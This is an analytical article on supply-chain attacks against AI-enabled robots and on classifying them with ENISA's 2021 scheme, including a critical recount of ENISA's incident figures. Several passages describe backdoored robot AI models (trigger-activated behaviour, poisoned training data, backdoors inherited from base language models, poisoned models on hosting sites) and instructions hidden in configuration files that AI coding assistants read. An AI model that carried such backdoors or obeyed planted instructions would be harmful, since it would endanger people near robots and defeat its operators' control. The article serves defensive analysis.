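# Supply-chain attacks on AI-enabled robots, and how to classify them with ENISA's scheme

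## What an AI-enabled robot is made of and who supplies it

An AI-enabled robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, feeds the readings to software that learned its behaviour from data, and acts on the result with motors. Most factory robots instead stay in one place and repeat motions that an engineer programmed. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, stresses that an AI-enabled robot works in a closed loop. A wrong reading or a bad decision leads to a movement that changes what the sensors pick up next, so the error can grow before anyone corrects it.

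Hardly any company makes a whole robot by itself. DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describe a typical robot as combining hardware, software and AI parts from several vendors, some open source, some off the shelf and some custom-built. They add that a part can work as designed on its own and still expose a weakness when combined with others. Each part has a supplier, who provides a product or service to another party, and a customer, who uses it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker first attacks a supplier and then uses that supplier to attack the customer.

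ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, set out a four-part scheme in *Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks* (2021). The scheme suits robot cases because an analyst must record how the attacker got in and what the attacker was after, separately for the supplier and the customer.

### A warehouse with 40 robots

A hypothetical warehouse runs 40 mobile robots, each a wheeled base with an arm that picks goods off shelves. The robot maker builds the base and the arm but buys the cameras from another firm. It loads each robot's computer with ROS 2, open-source software that passes messages between a robot's parts, and with packages that outside programmers wrote. The maker also runs a cloud service that monitors the fleet and sends it updates.

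The AI that moves the arms came from a separate supplier, an integrator, which is a firm that fits bought-in technology to a customer's site. The integrator downloaded a public vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, and trained it further on recordings from the warehouse. The warehouse company wrote none of the code and has contracts with two firms, the robot maker and the integrator.

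### Flaws and planted access

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit. It is usually unintentional, such as a check that a programmer forgot or an insecure default setting. A backdoor is access to a system, or behaviour in it, that is hidden from the owner. In an AI model, the hidden behaviour normally occurs only in response to a trigger, which is an input such as a phrase or an object in view.

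An accidental flaw differs from a planted one in how it got there, and inspecting the device may not reveal which it is. Suppose the warehouse finds that every camera accepts the same undocumented password. An engineer may have added it for testing and forgotten to remove it, or someone may have planted it to get in later. Either way, a stranger who learns the password can get in, and the warehouse has to block that access. To find out which it was, an investigator needs evidence from outside the camera, such as the vendor's record of who changed the code and when.

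### Sensors, motors and chips

A robot's lowest layer is its hardware. Cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings, inertial sensors measure the robot's motion, and force sensors detect contact. Actuators, each typically a motor with gearing, move the joints. Small chips run the individual sensors and motors, and a larger computer runs the AI.

A robot sold under one brand may contain parts from a dozen companies that its owner has never heard of, and the suppliers are spread over several countries. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report on Chinese robotics, China has 63 percent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid-robot components, while three German and Japanese firms (Schaeffler, THK and NSK) provide 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. Lidar and cameras often come from the car industry.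 Many Chinese robot makers depend on Jetson modules from the American company Nvidia for the AI computer.

An attacker who tampers with a sensor corrupts everything that depends on it. A doctored camera could add an object that is not there or leave out a person who is, and even a sound AI model would then plan around a false scene. A motor drive is the last step before movement, so an attacker who tampers with it can override a correct command, switch off the limits on speed and force, and defeat collision avoidance that worked properly at an earlier stage. Chips are harder to inspect than sensors or drives. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker could add malicious circuitry to a bought-in chip design, or alter the chip's layout at the factory, so that the change stays inactive until a particular sequence of events triggers it. Functional tests often miss such changes because the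 chip otherwise works correctly.

### Firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device to control its hardware. A warehouse robot has separate firmware in its cameras, motor drives, battery controller and main board. Each part's vendor usually writes the firmware, and the robot maker may pass it on without seeing the source code.

Feng and colleagues note that malicious firmware can survive a restart, and wiping the main computer does not remove it from a camera or a drive. An attacker could use it to falsify sensor data, change motor commands, leak recordings or, if every unit contains the same hidden code, stop a whole fleet at once.

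The standard protection is code signing. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each release, and the device checks that signature with a matching public key before installing anything. The check fails if someone has altered the file since it was signed. Secure boot applies the same idea every time the device starts. A small piece of unchangeable code verifies the next program to run, which verifies the one after it, up to the core of the operating system. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies on humanoid security in *SoK* and judged that these robots mostly run unsigned firmware and have weak update channels.

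A valid digital signature proves that the holder of the key released this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. If an attacker inserts code into the vendor's product before the vendor signs it, the malicious code gets a valid signature too.

### The operating system and ROS 2

The main computer usually runs some version of Linux, with the Robot Operating System (ROS 2) on top. *About ROS*, in the ROS 2 documentation, calls the framework the "plumbing" between a robot's parts. It is not an operating system in the usual sense, despite its name. Each job runs as a separate program, or node, and nodes exchange messages over named channels. In the warehouse, one node publishes camera images, a second plans a route from them, and a third passes speed commands to the wheels.

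Ready-made packages cover common jobs such as navigation and grasping. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, maintains some of them, and companies, universities and volunteers contribute many more. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 34,614 packages and about 984 million downloads in 2025, even with most of July's data missing, and lists 1,579 companies that work with ROS. One developer may download the same package many times, so downloads don't show how many robots use ROS. The number of packages matters more to a buyer, because no robot maker can read all that code, and a package often brings in others that the maker never chose.

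Anyone who plants code in one of these packages gains access to the robot's internal messages. If the maker has not restricted who may publish on which channel, a malicious node could copy the camera images or send its own speed commands to the wheels. Those commands would not come from the AI model, so an investigator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

Some software spans several layers. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that covers the whole path from motor-control messages to the collection and storage of training data. An attacker who compromised such a library could affect both a robot's motors and the models later trained on the data it collects.

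### AI models for perception, planning and action

*SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a review of robots that run on large AI models, splits the robot's work into steps. Perception turns sensor readings into observations, such as the location of a box. Planning breaks an instruction into smaller tasks. A policy chooses the next action, and a controller converts that action into motions the joints can perform. Large language models, or versions of them that also take images, usually do the planning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) both plans and chooses actions, so a worker can type "put the blue box on the cart" and the model produces arm movements from the camera image.

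A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Few robotics teams train a model from scratch. Most start from a base model that another organisation trained on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples from their own robot or site. Some instead use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the larger model behaves; the common kind is called LoRA. According to MERICS, well-known VLAs come from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Stanford and the robot maker Figure. Some are free to download. Nvidia, for example, offers its open VLA, Isaac GR00T 1.7, through LeRobot in partnership with Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site grew to 13 million users in 2025 and, according to Hugging Face (2026), held over two million models and half a million datasets that anyone can download.

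A backdoor in a model is stored in its weights, so reading the code does not reveal it. An attacker can plant one by controlling the training itself or by poisoning the training data with examples that always pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Gong and colleagues find that such attacks often succeed while barely reducing the model's normal performance, so a buyer who tests the robot on everyday tasks would see nothing unusual. They also find that the attacker typically needs inside access to the model and control over the training. An outsider would struggle to get both, but a model supplier has them as part of its normal work, so the origin of a model deserves as much attention as the origin of a chip.

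The problem can also start with a supplier further back than the firm that fine-tuned the model. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot model can inherit a backdoor from the language model it is built on, and that roboticists often cannot see what data went into that language model. Secure boot alone does not protect the weights, because the robot normally loads them after it has started up, so they need their own integrity check.

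### The vendor's cloud, the phone app and remote updates

The top layer is outside the robot. The maker's cloud service collects status data, stores maps, lets technicians diagnose faults remotely and sends out new software. A phone app often handles set-up and simple commands, either through the same cloud accounts or over a direct wireless link. The maker operates the service and the app, but commonly on servers rented from a general cloud company, so the buyer also depends on a supplier other than the one on its contract.

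The harm a compromised cloud can do depends on what runs there. Surve and colleagues describe robots that keep the fast control loop on board, because walking and handling objects often need corrections in under 10 milliseconds, and use the cloud for learning, status reports and updates. An attacker in that cloud would mostly have to wait for the next update or command. But Sinha and colleagues point out that many robot models are too large for the robot's own computer and run remotely. Every action then depends on the cloud, so whoever controls the cloud or the connection can change the robot's movements while it is working.

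Updates also let one attack affect many more robots. An attacker who tampers with the maker's update service can reach all 40 robots in one evening, along with every other customer's fleet, whereas tampering with a single camera on its way to the warehouse affects one robot.

### Three groups of supplier

The companies and people behind these layers fall into three groups. Component vendors supply what goes into the robot: sensors, motors, chips and their firmware. The authors of software packages belong with them, paid or not, although their work arrives by download. Cloud providers run the services that the robot depends on after delivery, including the app and the update servers. The third group has a hand in the model, and it contains several roles:

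- Data suppliers record or collect the examples for training.
- Base-model developers train the large general model.
- Fine-tuners continue the training for a particular robot or task.
- Adapter publishers release the small add-on files.
- Model-hosting sites store models, adapters and datasets and pass them on.
- Integrators choose a model, connect it to the robot and put the system to work.

One firm can hold more than one role. The warehouse's integrator is also its fine-tuner, and since the company let the integrator record its own aisles and shelves, the warehouse is itself a data supplier. With arrows running from supplier to customer, the chain looks like this:

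```
COMPONENTS
  chip makers --> camera maker ---+
  motor and drive makers ---------+--> robot maker --> warehouse
  ROS 2 package authors ----------+

CLOUD
  server company --> robot maker's cloud and app --> warehouse

MODEL
  data suppliers --> base-model developer --> hosting site
                 --> integrator (fine-tunes) --> warehouse
```

Each party in the middle of a supply chain is both a customer of the one before it and a supplier to the one after it. The camera maker may receive a bad chip and, a month later, supply 40 bad cameras. The warehouse has contracts with the robot maker and the integrator, so it can question them. It has no agreement with the chip makers, the package authors or the base-model developer, and may not know their names.

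One company can supply more than one group, so a supplier's name doesn't reliably show which group an attack belongs to. Nvidia sells the computing modules inside many robots and also publishes a VLA, GR00T. A tampered Jetson module would be a component case, while a tampered copy of GR00T would be a model case. The robot maker also appears twice in the warehouse's chain, for the machine it delivered and for the service it still runs.

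## ENISA's classification and the 24 incidents behind it

An investigator who knows that an attack on the warehouse came through the robot maker still has to find out how the attacker got into the company, what the attacker changed or stole there, and how that led to the warehouse. In the scheme that ENISA published in July 2021, the answers go into a table with four columns: an attack technique and an asset for the supplier, and the same two for the customer. An asset is anything of value that the attacker targeted.

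ENISA developed the scheme with researchers from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The agency applied it to 24 incidents that became public between January 2020 and early July 2021, none of which involved a robot.

### The four parts and their entries

| Part | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier: attack technique | Malware infection | Malicious software on the supplier's machines, such as spyware that steals employees' passwords |
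| | Social engineering | Tricking people at the supplier, for example with fake apps or phishing (fraudulent messages that look genuine) |
| | Brute-force attack | Guessing a password by trying many of them |
| | Exploiting a software vulnerability | Using a flaw in a program |
| | Exploiting a configuration vulnerability | Using a wrong setting or a set-up error |
| | Physical attack or modification | Breaking into a building or altering hardware |
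| | Open-source intelligence (OSINT) | Finding passwords, access keys or usernames by searching online |
| | Counterfeiting | Making a malicious imitation, such as a fake USB stick |
| Supplier: asset | Pre-existing software | Programs that the supplier uses, including databases, cloud applications and firmware |
| | Software libraries | Packages by third parties that the supplier installs |
| | Code | Source code or finished software that the supplier produces |
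| | Configurations | Passwords, access keys, firewall rules, web addresses |
| | Data | Information about the supplier, sensor values, certificates, personal data |
| | Processes | Updates, backups, validation, the signing of certificates |
| | Hardware | Hardware that the supplier produces, chips, valves, USB devices |
| | People | Individuals with access to data, systems or other people |
| Customer: attack technique | Trusted relationship | Using the customer's trust in the supplier, for example in an automatic update or a certificate |
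| | Drive-by compromise | Infecting people who visit a website |
| | Phishing | Messages that impersonate the supplier, such as fake update notices |
| | Malware infection | Backdoors, remote-access tools, ransomware (which locks files until the victim pays) |
| | Physical attack or modification | Breaking in or altering hardware |
| | Counterfeiting | Fake USB devices, altered circuit boards, people posing as the supplier's staff |
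| Customer: asset | Data | Payment data, video, documents, emails, intellectual property |
| | Personal data | Customer data, employee records, login details |
| | Software | Access to the customer's source code, or changes to its software |
| | Processes | Documents about internal operations, or new malicious processes |
| | Bandwidth | The customer's internet connection, used to flood other sites with traffic, send spam or spread an infection |
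| | Financial | Cryptocurrency, bank accounts, money transfers |
| | People | Individuals whose position or knowledge interests the attacker |

These 29 entries come from four detailed tables, one for each part. ENISA's overview table differs slightly. It leaves out physical attack and counterfeiting on the supplier's side, adds "Supplier" as a supplier asset, and lists intellectual property as a separate customer asset. An analyst using only the overview would have nowhere to record that someone altered a chip at the factory, so the detailed tables are the ones to use for robots.

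ENISA's main rule is to record how the attack happened as the technique and what it targeted as the asset. Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer at the robot maker into giving up a password, then replaces the next update for the fleet. The technique is social engineering. The asset is the update process, and also the code if the attacker changed the software itself. ENISA leaves out details that don't affect how the attack is classified. If an attacker found a password online, the technique is open-source intelligence, whether the password had leaked, was a factory default or came from a black market.

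A column can have more than one entry. When a customer installs a supplier's update that contains malware, the analyst records both a trusted relationship and a malware infection. "Unknown" is not in any of the lists, but ENISA writes it wherever the facts are missing, because a supplier may not know how the attackers got in or may prefer not to say. Two of the four columns for SITA, a company that handles passenger data for airlines, contain only that word. An analyst should write "Unknown" rather than leave a blank, since a blank could also mean that nobody investigated.

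### Codecov, column by column

Codecov sells tools that show software developers how much of their code their tests run. Its customers include IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In April 2021, the company reported a break-in, which ENISA uses as an example to demonstrate its scheme.

Codecov distributed some of its software as Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An error in how the company built these images left valid login details inside, and the attackers extracted them. The first column therefore reads "exploiting configuration vulnerability". The attackers used the login details to alter a script that Codecov provided for its customers to run. Since the script is software that the supplier produced, the second column reads "code".

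The customers downloaded and ran the altered script because it came from Codecov, so the third column is "trusted relationship". The script sent the attackers sensitive information, including login details for the customers' own systems. Several customers then reported that the attackers had used this information to reach source code. ENISA entered "software" in the fourth column because source code was the last asset the attackers reached.

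Another analyst could reasonably fill in this table differently. The attackers found the login details in a package available online, which also resembles open-source intelligence. A malicious script running on a customer's machine closely resembles a malware infection. The stolen login details also count as personal data under the scheme's definitions. None of this makes the published row wrong, but two analysts will get comparable tables only if they first agree whether to record every step or just the main ones.

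### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks, including Orion. In December 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the company, gathered information there for a long time and planted malicious software in Orion. Customers downloaded the altered program, and the attackers used it to steal their information. Security researchers attributed the operation to APT29, a Russian group.

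ENISA lists three techniques for the attack on the supplier: exploiting a software vulnerability, brute force and social engineering. In its description of the case, however, ENISA writes that the attackers "possibly" got in through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, by guessing a password, or by tricking someone. The three techniques are therefore possible explanations, but a reader who saw only the table would assume that the attackers had used all of them. Marking each entry as confirmed or suspected would help, though the original scheme does not provide for this.

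The other columns are easier to fill in. The attackers inserted their software while SolarWinds was turning Orion's source code into a finished program, so both the build process and the code were targets. For the customers, the techniques were a trusted relationship and a malware infection, and the asset was data.

| Case | Technique against supplier | Supplier asset | Technique against customer | Customer asset |
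|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov | Exploiting configuration vulnerability | Code | Trusted relationship | Software |
| SolarWinds | Exploiting software vulnerability, brute-force attack, social engineering | Processes, code | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Data |

The break-ins at the two suppliers have little in common, but in both cases a legitimate vendor used its normal channel to send customers software that attackers had changed.

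### Two attacks in sequence

ENISA divides the life cycle of a supply-chain attack into two stages, the intrusion at the supplier and the intrusion at the customer. It compares each stage to the work of an advanced persistent threat (APT), an attacker who chooses a particular target and pursues it over a long period. The access gained at the supplier links the two stages, which can differ in every other respect, including technique and duration.

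The two stages differed greatly in the case of Ledger, which sells small devices for storing the keys to cryptocurrency. In July 2020 attackers used valid login details to get into its sales database and steal customer records. In the second stage, they used those records for phishing and extortion. By June 2021 customers were also receiving counterfeit Ledger devices in the post, which prompted them to enter their security keys and sent the keys to the attackers. The attack did not require any flaw in Ledger's own products.

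A chain can also have more than two links. In July 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in remote-management software from Kaseya, an IT company whose customers include firms that run computer systems for other businesses. The attackers installed ransomware on the businesses' machines through those firms. The firms were both Kaseya's customers and the businesses' suppliers, but ENISA put the case into one row that leaves them out. A longer chain is easier to follow with one row for each link, so that the customer in one row becomes the supplier in the next.

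The comparison with APTs fits some of the 24 cases better than others. ENISA counts at least eleven in which investigators identified a known APT group. But in the NetBeans case, the malware spread by itself through programming projects on GitHub, infecting developers who downloaded them and then those developers' own projects. An analyst can fill in all four columns without deciding how advanced the attacker was.

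### Why ENISA did not reuse an existing framework

Security teams could already describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE that lists the techniques attackers use at each stage of an intrusion and gives each one a code. It includes "Supply Chain Compromise" as a way of getting initial access. ENISA considers that entry useful for alerting a company to the risk, but too general for studying the attacks, because it covers little of the relationship between supplier and customer.

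The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, sets out the steps an attacker takes to reach a goal. ENISA also finds these steps too general. A supply-chain attack contains at least two attacks, and ENISA's four columns are meant to show these attacks and how they connect.

The frameworks can be used together despite both objections, and ENISA intends its scheme to complement ATT&CK. Three of ENISA's customer-side techniques carry ATT&CK codes: trusted relationship (T1199), drive-by compromise (T1189) and phishing (T1566). An investigator at the warehouse could use the four columns for a one-line summary and ATT&CK for a detailed account of each half of the attack. ENISA also recommends using a separate EU incident taxonomy alongside its own scheme, because governments use that taxonomy to coordinate their response but it does not cover supply chains in detail.

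### What ENISA found in 2021

ENISA counted how often each entry occurred in the 24 incidents, and several of the results became widely quoted. In 66 percent of the incidents, how the attackers got into the supplier was unknown. Attackers targeted the supplier's code in 66 percent, abused the customer's trust in 62 percent and sought the customer's data in 58 percent. These figures come from a small group of public cases that span about 18 months and are more than five years old.

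ENISA reported that the attackers' method was unknown in 66 percent of cases. They could have used a software flaw, a stolen password or a phone call. PortSwigger's *EU study warns of growing trend where one attack can leave countless organizations vulnerable* incorrectly says that attackers exploited an unknown vulnerability in those cases. A company that relied on this misreading might spend its money on finding obscure flaws, when the actual lesson concerns investigation and disclosure.

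The method used against customers was unknown in fewer than 9 percent of cases, a far smaller share than for suppliers. ENISA points out that 83 percent of the suppliers were technology companies, and suspects that they either had weak security practices or were reluctant to share what they knew. It also allows that some attacks were complex and that suppliers discovered them late. The warehouse's staff may therefore be able to show that a bad update reached the robots, but only the robot maker can find out how it was compromised.

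### Recounting the annex

An annex to the 2021 report contains a completed table for every incident, so readers can check the report's percentages, some of which do not match the tables.

| Entry | Printed figure | Incidents in the annex, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier technique: unknown | 66% | 15 | 62.5% |
| Supplier technique: software vulnerability | 16% | 5 | 20.8% |
| Supplier asset: code | 66% | 17 | 70.8% |
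| Supplier asset: data | 20% | 5 | 20.8% |
| Supplier asset: processes | 12% | 3 | 12.5% |
| Customer technique: trusted relationship | 62% | 14 | 58.3% |
| Customer technique: malware infection | 62% | 16 | 66.7% |
| Customer asset: data, including personal data | 58% | 14 | 58.3% |
| Customer asset: people | 16% | 6 | 25.0% |
| Customer asset: financial | 8% | 2 | 8.3% |

None of the 24 tables lists software libraries or hardware as a supplier asset. None lists physical attack or counterfeiting as a technique used against a supplier.

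Some of the differences are only rounding. ENISA seems to have dropped the decimals, so that 20.8 became 20 and 12.5 became 12. Five of the other differences are of exactly one incident each, and an error in the table for SYNNEX, a technology distributor, could explain all five. That table is identical to the one on the previous page for MonPass, a Mongolian certificate authority. In the MonPass case, visitors to a website downloaded malware. The SYNNEX text describes attackers who used the distributor to reach its customers' applications in Microsoft's cloud, and it does not mention an infected website.

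Suppose the original SYNNEX table listed an unknown technique, a supplier asset other than code, and a trusted relationship without malware. Unknown methods would then rise to 16, software vulnerabilities would fall to 4, code would fall to 16, and trusted relationships and malware would each come to 15. Out of 24 incidents, with the decimals cut off, those counts give the printed 66, 16, 66, 62 and 62 percent. ENISA has not published such a correction, but this explanation is likely because it requires one copying mistake rather than five separate miscounts.

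ENISA's printed figure for people doesn't match its incident tables. Six of the 24 tables list people as a customer asset, which is 25 percent. Four of those six list no other customer asset, so ENISA may have counted only those four, which would give 16.7 percent. But it can't have applied the same rule to financial assets, because the printed 8 percent is right only if Kaseya counts, and Kaseya's table lists data as well as financial assets.

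ENISA classifies the attack on the supplier in the Ledger incident in two different ways. In the main chapter it codes the method as open-source intelligence. In the annex it codes it as "unknown" and explains that nobody knows how the attackers got the login details. If the chapter is right, the annex total for unknown methods drops from 15 to 14 of the 24 incidents (58 percent), and the total for open-source intelligence rises from one to two.

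The broad findings hold on any of these counts. The method was unknown in well over half the incidents, and code was a target in about two thirds or slightly more. But the percentages look more exact than they are, because each incident is worth 4.2 percentage points. *Contrasting global approaches for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains* (2022) repeats the figures as 62, 66 and 58 percent. Anyone reusing them would do better to write "15 of 24 in the annex tables" and avoid the small categories, such as "people", where the count could be four or six.

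The percentages also cannot be added up. Eight incidents have both a trusted relationship and a malware infection, so they count towards both totals.

A larger problem for robot makers is that the sample includes only attacks that someone discovered and made public, and that ENISA then accepted as supply-chain attacks. ENISA acknowledges that others may have gone undetected. The 66 percent for code is therefore a share of known incidents, not the probability that an attacker will target a robot maker's code. The zero for hardware is weak evidence that tampering with components is rare, because an altered chip is hard to find. The incident closest to a compromised robot part is probably Unimax, whose low-cost phones arrived with spyware that owners could not remove even with a full reset. ENISA recorded the supplier asset as code because the malicious part was software, so the hardware count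 leaves out a device that was already compromised when it was sold.

### The forecast of a fourfold rise

ENISA also forecast that 2021 would bring four times as many supply-chain attacks as 2020. It had 8 incidents from 2020 and 16 from 2021, and about half of 2021 had passed. The calculation appears to be:

```
16 incidents in half a year x 2 = 32 for the whole of 2021
32 / 8 incidents in 2020        = 4
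```

With so few incidents, excluding or moving one or two changes the forecast. The Kaseya and SYNNEX attacks both happened in July, so the first six months contained at most 14 of the 16 incidents. Doubling 14 gives 28, or 3.5 times the 2020 figure. ENISA lists the July 2020 theft at Ledger under 2021 because it sorts incidents by when they became public. Moving only this incident to 2020 would leave 15 in 2021 and 9 in 2020, lowering the forecast to about 3.3 times the 2020 figure.

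The calculation also assumes that researchers were equally likely to find and report an attack in both years. That is doubtful because the SolarWinds discovery in December 2020 drew a lot of attention to this kind of attack just before the second period began. Some of the apparent rise in 2021 could have come from people looking harder. Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* that more reports of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than a faster pace of attacks.

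The agency's next annual report, published in October 2021, covered eight other categories of threat and referred readers to the July report for supply chains (ENISA, 2021). It therefore did not establish whether the fourfold rise took place. The rise is a projection from half a year of data, and citing it as actual growth would be inaccurate.

### ENISA's later reports

Ifigeneia Lella, one of the editors of the 2021 report, says in the slides *Understanding Supply Chain Attacks* that the scheme would make results comparable if ENISA updated the study. The agency's annual reports have continued to cover supply chains, and one edition, summarised in ENISA's *Cyber Threats*, ranks supply-chain attacks among seven prime threats. But the recent editions take a different form.

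The 2025 edition covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues put supply-chain risks at 10.6 percent of "threat categories", behind mobile devices (42.4 percent), the web (27.3 percent) and the systems that run industrial equipment (18.2 percent). These can hardly be shares of all incidents, because attacks that flood a website with traffic made up 76.7 percent of incidents and the only category they could fit is web threats. The 10.6 percent therefore does not mean that one incident in ten was a supply-chain attack. The 2021 study has no comparable figure, because every case in it was a supply-chain attack.

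The supply-chain cases in that edition appear under "cyber dependencies", a broader category than the two-part attack of 2021. Boutemeur and colleagues describe each case in a sentence or two, without the four columns. In March 2025, a data breach at Plus Service, which runs a platform for several Italian transport companies, disabled one operator's ticketing systems for two days. North Korean attackers published malicious packages that imitated legitimate ones, which the 2021 rules exclude. The report also covers attacks on the AI supply chain, which were absent from the 24 incidents. Attackers placed poisoned models on hosting sites and distributed malicious packages for the Python programming language. Another method hides malicious instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read.

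Dependencies became the main theme of the next edition, published on September 22, 2026. ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, describes them as giving attackers more ways in. In the report itself, ENISA (2026) states that attacks on supply chains, outside providers and cloud services continued to cause large incidents during 2025. Its summary gives no percentage for these attacks, and the report has chapters on types of attacker, economic sectors and vulnerabilities but none on supply chains.

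The number of incidents rose to 8,257, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the 2026 edition covers January to December 2025, and the first half of that year is in both editions. Hinton (2026) also warns in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* that three of the year-on-year trends do not hold.

Classifying newer cases in the 2021 format means working from their descriptions, which do not always contain enough detail. Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, reports an example from the 2026 edition in which ransomware hit an IT company in Sweden. The attack affected about 200 local and regional authorities and disrupted human resources reporting systems. The supplier's half of the table is easy to start, with malware on its systems and an unknown point of entry. The customers' half is harder because they lost a service, but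 it is not clear that anyone attacked them.

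## Deciding whether a case is a supply-chain attack

Before filling in the four columns for the Swedish case, an analyst has to decide whether it belongs in the table. ENISA requires two attacks, one on a supplier and a second, through that supplier, on a customer. The customer may be the final user or another supplier further along the chain. If either attack is missing, ENISA writes, the case is "probably" not a supply-chain attack.

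The Swedish case fails the second half of this test because the published facts don't show that the attackers went on from the IT company to attack the authorities it served. The warehouse could end up in the same position if ransomware took down the robot maker's cloud and all 40 robots stopped. The warehouse would lose a day's work without anyone having attacked it.

By mid-2021, people were using the label "supply-chain attack" for many incidents that only resembled one. ENISA warned that misclassified cases lead to wrong conclusions about trends, so it applied the label strictly and explained which cases it had left out.

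### What ENISA left out

Three of the excluded cases involve software packages. In December 2020, attackers uploaded malicious packages to RubyGems, a site that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. In March 2021, a security researcher uploaded malicious packages to npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript, under the names of components that well-known companies use. A company's tools could then fetch the outsider's package instead of the company's own, which is called dependency confusion. A month later, attackers uploaded an npm package that impersonated a popular one.

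ENISA leaves out all three cases because there was no clear attack on a supplier's assets. Nobody altered an existing package or broke into the sites. By the same logic, someone who sells fake batteries under a battery maker's name has not attacked the maker's factory.

ENISA did count one case as a supply-chain attack even though the attackers didn't break into the supplier. In June 2021, it emerged that they had got Microsoft to sign a malicious driver, a program that lets Windows work with a piece of hardware. Microsoft checks drivers before signing them, and customers rely on that signature, so the attackers had defeated one of the supplier's own processes. By the same reasoning, uploading a poisoned model to a site that hosts AI models is not in itself an attack on the site, but getting it past a safety check whose result the site shows to users would be much closer to one.

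The excluded case most relevant to robot parts is a flaw in Xiongmai firmware, which runs in video recorders and internet-connected cameras. A security researcher published the flaw in February 2020 under a title that called it a backdoor. ENISA left it out because nobody had reported that it was used to attack a customer, so it doesn't matter here whether Xiongmai put the access there on purpose. For the same reason, ENISA excluded flaws in extensions for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, and in several online marketplaces for free software.

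The Centreon case is harder to classify because it had real victims. Over three years, attackers broke into French IT providers through outdated copies of Centreon's system-monitoring software that were reachable from the internet. Investigators attributed the campaign to Sandworm, a Russian group. ENISA does not count it as a supply-chain attack, because the attackers never compromised Centreon itself and the flaws in the software were unintentional, though ENISA's footnotes include a headline with the phrase "3-Year Long Supply Chain Attack".

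The victims were IT providers with clients of their own, so the answer could have been different. If the attackers had used one provider's access to get into a client's systems, that provider would have been the attacked supplier and the client would have been the attacked customer.

### Accellion, Xcode and Unimax

ENISA did not apply its test consistently to the 24 incidents it kept. Accellion, which sells software for sharing files securely, reported in December 2020 that attackers were exploiting several previously unknown flaws in its File Transfer Appliance. The attackers stole customers' files and threatened to publish them. ENISA's table lists a software vulnerability and code on the supplier's side, but its description doesn't mention anyone breaking into Accellion or changing its code. The attackers found flaws in a product and used them against its customers, as in the Centreon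 case.

Accellion's customers could not have installed a fix for flaws that nobody had reported, whereas Centreon's were running old versions. That difference affects who is to blame, but ENISA's test depends on who was attacked. The Accellion case would meet that test if the attackers had broken into appliances that the company itself ran for its customers. ENISA doesn't report this in its summary, so by its own account the case should not be on the list.

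For robots, it helps to ask who runs the machine that the attacker broke into. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the fleet software. If the software is on the robot maker's server and the attacker then sends commands to the warehouse's robots, there are two attacks, one on the maker and one on the warehouse. If the software is on the warehouse's own server, there is only one attack.

The Xcode case falls short of being a supply-chain attack more clearly than Accellion does. Xcode is Apple's program for writing Mac and iPhone apps. In March 2021, researchers reported a malicious copy of a real Xcode project that installed a backdoor on the computer of any developer who built it. ENISA acknowledges that it is unclear whether the attackers ever delivered the copy to anyone or attacked any customer. They also left the original project untouched, and ENISA gave that same reason for excluding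 the npm look-alike that appeared a month later.

"Attempted" or "suspected" would describe the Xcode case better. The best defence of the entry is that app developers are suppliers too, so an infected developer could have passed malicious code on to everyone who installed their apps. But this only shows that an attack might have happened, and the Xiongmai flaw also might have led to one.

In the Unimax case, by contrast, the attack on the customers is well established. People bought phones that already contained spyware, some of them through a US government assistance programme. But nobody knows who put the spyware there. Transsion, another manufacturer whose phones contained the same malware, blamed an unnamed vendor in its supply chain. This is weak evidence about Unimax, since Transsion is a different company and had an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

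The case still counts as a supply-chain attack under most of the plausible explanations. If an outsider broke into Unimax or one of its vendors, there were two attacks. If a vendor hid the spyware from Unimax, the vendor attacked Unimax's product first and then used it to attack the phone buyers. The case fails only if Unimax knew about the spyware, because then nobody attacked the supplier. It was therefore reasonable for ENISA to include the case, provided the analyst marks the attack on the supplier as presumed. The same applies to Aisino, whose tax software for businesses in China contained malware of unknown origin.

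These disputes hardly change ENISA's totals. Without Accellion and Xcode, the share of incidents in which attackers targeted the supplier's code falls from 17 of 24 (71 percent) to 15 of 22 (68 percent). The disputes matter more to an analyst who uses the list as precedent, because Accellion and Centreon support opposite conclusions about an ordinary flaw in a robot's software.

### ENISA's newer advice on packages

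ENISA has since changed its treatment of malicious packages. *ENISA Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers* (Leguesse and Gavrila, 2025), a draft for public comment, repeats the 2021 model of suppliers, customers and their assets, and states that a supply-chain attack "typically" has two linked stages. But it lists four types of supply-chain attack, and only one, the compromise of a legitimate package, clearly passes the 2021 test. The other three are new packages that are malicious from the start, dependency confusion, and typosquatting, in which an attacker picks a package name that a developer might type by mistake.

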